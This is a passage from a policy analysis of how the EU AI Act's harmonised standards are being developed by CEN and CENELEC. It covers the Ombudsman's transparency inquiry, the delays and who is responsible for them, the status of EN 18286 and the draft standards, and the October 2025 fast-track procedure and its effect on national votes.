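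The Commission disagrees because, in its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. No standard written for the AI Act had reached that stage when the Commission replied. Agendas, minutes and experts' contributions never acquire legal effects, so the Commission concludes that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover them. It also concludes that it must refuse access where disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest.

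The Commission's distinction follows from the Court's reasoning about legal effects, but it doesn't settle the matter. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court took no position on documents about the process. There may be a public interest in those documents regardless of their legal status. If JTC 21 considers a strict test for bias but adopts a weaker one, the public is entitled to read the weaker test once the standard is cited, but may never learn who argued against the strict one.

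This is hard to test in court because EU access rules apply only to documents that an institution holds. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The department responsible answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. But five of its officials in the AI Office unit that follows the work can log in to JTC 21's folders, where the Commission says the minutes are kept. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a formal review of the refusal, so it remains unclear whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can open on someone else's platform.

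### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies. The rules it wanted would require the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants to name their clients, minutes and working documents to be public, and membership to be better balanced.

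European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that this seemed "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". She asked 13 questions and requested documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

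The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail, but rejected the expert-group rules as unsuitable. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude AI providers and their expertise. The Commission added that disclosure would first require an assessment of its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that private organisations decide their own structure and procedures.

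The first reason has some merit, since a committee on AI standards without any AI companies would probably write worse standards. But companies could still take part if they had to say whom they represent, and so could consultants if they had to name their clients. The Commission objects to disclosure because of an effect on sales that it hasn't yet assessed, which is a weak reason to keep affiliations secret.

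In April, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work and promotes inclusiveness, but found that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary on the European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected the resulting standards to meaningful review, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to do what it can to promote greater transparency in those bodies, and made other suggestions, which the summary doesn't list.

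The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised that request. Both sides can claim some support. The finding favours the Commission and, indirectly, CEN and CENELEC, whose own conduct the Ombudsman did not investigate because she supervises EU institutions. But Anjinho's request for more transparency strongly suggests that she did not think the present arrangements were good enough. Public responses from the Commission or from CEN and CENELEC are hard to find so far.

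The Commission has some means to act. Its AI request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation, and a future request could ask them to publish figures by type of employer. The list of participants required by the October 2026 proposal would also help, particularly if it named consultants' clients.

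## How do they answer complaints about delay, and did the remedy weaken the national vote?

CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines for the AI standards, in April and August 2025. The second date may have been a mistake, but *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, counts it as missed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set their own target of the fourth quarter of 2026. By then they had produced only one harmonised standard.

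The European Union postponed the Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Where each standard stands

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the Parliament's timeline confirms the month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it a harmonised standard in July, but companies had no presumption of conformity until October.

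The Parliament's researchers found that all the other standards were still in development in October. The table combines that finding with the July list from Luxembourg's standards body in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). It also uses dates from *prEN 18228* (2026) by Finland's SFS, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

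| Subject | Standard | Latest published position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finnish comment round from 10 May to 9 July 2026, German one from 11 September to 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to Enquiry on 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development; Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
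| Datasets and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development; working drafts expected around the end of 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development; Enquiry planned for February 2026 |

Work on accuracy and robustness is harder to trace. In December 2025, the plan was to cover them in the second part of prEN 18229, with an Enquiry in February 2026. By July, that part covered transparency, and Luxembourg's list of major drafts included no general standard on accuracy or robustness.

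### Is half of the delay the Commission's?

In March 2026, at a meeting between a European Parliament committee and the Commission, speakers referred to standards taking eight years on average. CEN and CENELEC replied that the figure was too high and that responsibility for the time was shared. In CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, they divide the life of a harmonised standard into three periods, using averages for 2024 across all fields:

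- The Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt its request.
- Drafting takes 3.1 years for a standard written in Europe and 4.4 years for one based on an international text.
- Submission and citation take 1.2 years, of which 0.3 are CEN and CENELEC's and 0.9 the Commission's.

CEN and CENELEC conclude that they account for "around half of the total time", but in their own figures, drafting plus their part of submission takes 57% of the total for a European text and 64% for an international one. They have since stopped offering standards for citation in quarterly batches, and they report that the Commission's citation time fell to 0.7 years in 2026.

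CEN and CENELEC also argue that the Commission slows down the drafting itself. Assessors working for the Commission, known as HAS consultants, check whether a draft meets the legal request, and the committee may have to revise it. Standards that aren't harmonised skip these checks, and the European ones took 2.6 years to draft and the international ones 2.7. They say this "demonstrates" that the checks and the citation procedure are the main reason harmonised standards take longer.

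It doesn't demonstrate that. Citation happens after drafting, so it can't explain a difference in drafting time. The two groups of standards also differ in more than the checks. A harmonised standard has to cover what a law requires, and companies have more reason to argue over its wording because authorities will judge their products by it. Both factors would slow a committee down even if no consultant read the draft.

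The gap is about half a year for European texts, so even if the checks caused all of it, 2.6 of the 3.1 years would remain. For international texts the gap is 1.8 years, but part of that is probably the work of adapting a text written for the world market to EU law, which someone would have to do even if the Commission didn't check the result. A better test would record how long each draft waited for an assessment and how long the committee then spent fixing it.

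Two drafts from the same JTC 21 working group give CEN and CENELEC's argument some support. The group agreed on the quality management text on 14 October 2025, and the Enquiry opened on 30 October. It finished the risk management draft in December and sent it to the Commission before the Enquiry, as ETUC reported. The Finnish comment round didn't open until May. In between, the Commission announced that it would assess every requested AI standard before its Enquiry. Some of the five-month wait may have gone on revisions or translation.

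The checks also find problems. When the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, it identified changes the text needed before it could qualify as a harmonised standard, and the drafters began what ETUC called "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". The time spent on this is hard to count as bureaucratic delay, because without the changes the Commission would have refused to cite the finished standard.

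Drafting took most of the time for EN 18286. About three years and two months passed between the Commission's request and adoption, close to the average for a European text, and citation took another three months. The Commission's original deadline of just under two years was unrealistic, because CEN and CENELEC need longer than that on average even for a standard with no Commission checks, but they accepted it.

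People close to the work have mostly blamed the delay on drafting. In slides for the Council of the European Union, JTC 21's secretariat cited the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the number of experts new to writing standards. Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible. At the time, the working group on risk management was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, and the datasets project needed more contributors.

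### Penalties and common specifications

CEN and CENELEC don't discuss penalties for late delivery in their March paper, but their account of shared responsibility gives a reason not to impose them. A fine would punish standards bodies partly for months that a draft spent with the Commission. It also wouldn't supply the experts they lack, most of whom work for other organizations. But without a penalty, missing a deadline has little consequence for the standards bodies. They missed two, and legislators moved the date on which companies must comply.

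The AI Act contains a different kind of remedy. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that don't fit the request or deal poorly with fundamental rights. It may do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is expected within a reasonable period. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity.

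Common specifications would move the decision from the national standards bodies to representatives of the Member States' governments. Germany would still have a say, but through a ministry instead of DIN. That prospect gives CEN and CENELEC a strong reason to deliver quickly, even if they have to depart somewhat from their usual procedure. The Commission has already done without them for general-purpose AI models, where it has requested no standards and points companies to a code of practice. However, as European Parliament Research notes, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

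### What the Technical Boards changed in October 2025

The Technical Boards first stopped JTC 21, on 30 September 2025, from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through the Enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments, according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

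At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the Boards changed the procedure for the drafts themselves:

1. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups receive each draft for information and final comments.
3. The draft goes to the Enquiry as usual.
4. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a Formal Vote.
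5. JTC 21 deals with the Enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

The law firm CMS says in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that CEN and CENELEC were relying on existing rules. This is partly right, because a committee could already skip the Formal Vote if it accepted no technical changes after the Enquiry. Now a positive Enquiry vote is enough to skip it, and even a comment that everyone agrees with has to wait.

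### The objections and the reply

Some of the strongest objections came from people who were writing the standards. On 23 October 2025 the leaders of several JTC 21 projects asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected to drafting groups of handpicked experts, which they considered against the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardization. CMS reports that drafters also thought the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardization. The critics' experience of the system makes their objections harder to dismiss, though the project leaders also had an interest in keeping control of their own drafts.

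CEN and CENELEC answered the same day. They called the departure "exceptional" and said it was meant to ensure timely delivery, as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports. In a longer statement, they add that the measure is temporary, that the working groups still see each draft, and that the Enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission backed the decision at the Copenhagen meeting.

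The statement also mentions consultation with the Annex III organisations, but not whether they agreed. Public criticism of the decision from ANEC or ETUC is hard to find. ETUC's newsletter reports only that some working group experts were concerned and that JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. It does not describe what the plan changed.

The reply is right that the Enquiry stays open and anyone can still comment, but it doesn't answer the main objection. People can no longer expect a good comment to change the standard before companies start using it. According to CMS, the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Equality bodies and consumer groups may have the most to say about these subjects.

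### What is left of a country's say?

Each country still votes, with the usual thresholds, so the Boards kept the national delegation principle in its narrowest sense. But a mirror committee can normally also propose better wording at the Enquiry and see how JTC 21 responds before voting on the finished text. On the fast track, it votes only once, when it can no longer improve the text.

Suppose Malta's mirror committee notices that a test for bias gives unreliable results for small minorities. In the ordinary procedure, JTC 21 must decide how to handle the comment, and a good technical point from Malta can succeed as easily as one from Germany. On the fast track, Malta can object only by voting no. Its vote is one of 29 in the EEA count and, under CEN's rule, carries about 0.1% of the population. Under the same rule, Germany and France need only Austria to block a draft, so they could credibly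 threaten to block it unless the drafters met their concerns beforehand. Postponing comments therefore disadvantages small countries more than large ones.

The fast track also undercuts CEN and CENELEC's case against giving civil society a vote. They say a good argument often counts for more than a vote, but on the fast track an argument made at the Enquiry can't affect the first edition unless it persuades enough countries to vote no. Annex III organisations also lose their second chance to comment, which comes with the Formal Vote.

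A defender could fairly say that, for countries with active experts, the Enquiry comes late in the process. National experts had worked on these drafts for years, and JTC 21 was launching internal ballots on the trustworthiness drafts in late 2025, before their Enquiry. But the Copenhagen meeting drew participants from only 22 European countries, while CEN and CENELEC each have 34 members. In a country that is not closely involved, the Enquiry may be the first time anyone reads the whole text closely.

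The harm this does depends on how soon JTC 21 can correct the standard, and is modest if the correction arrives within a year. A new harmonised standard takes more than three years to draft on average. A revision should be quicker, but companies could rely on the flawed version in the meantime.

### How has it worked so far?

EN 18286, the only AI standard cited so far, appears to have gone through the full procedure. Its Enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed in June. The standard therefore provides little evidence about the shortcut, but it does suggest that the full procedure can produce a text that societal groups support. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says that its experts contributed from the beginning and that the standard means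 stronger safeguards for consumers.

CEN and CENELEC's announcements of EN 18286 give no vote totals, and published Enquiry results for the six delayed drafts are hard to find. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether any country has voted no because its comments would have to wait.

The national comment rounds have been uneven. Germany's round on the risk management draft opened two months after Finland's had closed. DIN issued an English edition in June, later withdrew it, and used a German and English edition for the autumn round. Either the European Enquiry ran unusually long or restarted, or Germans who waited for a text in their own language commented after the main vote. The second possibility would weaken CEN and CENELEC's defence of the national route, which rests partly on serving people in their own language. In Norway, the national body publicly appealed for comments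 on the AI standards in June, and *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reported that the country's technology sector had been quiet.

The postponement of the Act's duties has also weakened the case for the shortcut. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its Enquiry to citation, including nearly six months between the end of the Enquiry and adoption. At that pace, a draft that enters the Enquiry by mid-December 2026 can go through comments and a Formal Vote and still be cited by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply. The risk management and cybersecurity drafts are well ahead of that mid-December cutoff. If a draft enters the Enquiry in the first half of 2027, skipping the comments and Formal Vote could determine whether companies have the standard in time, but they would still have little time to apply it.
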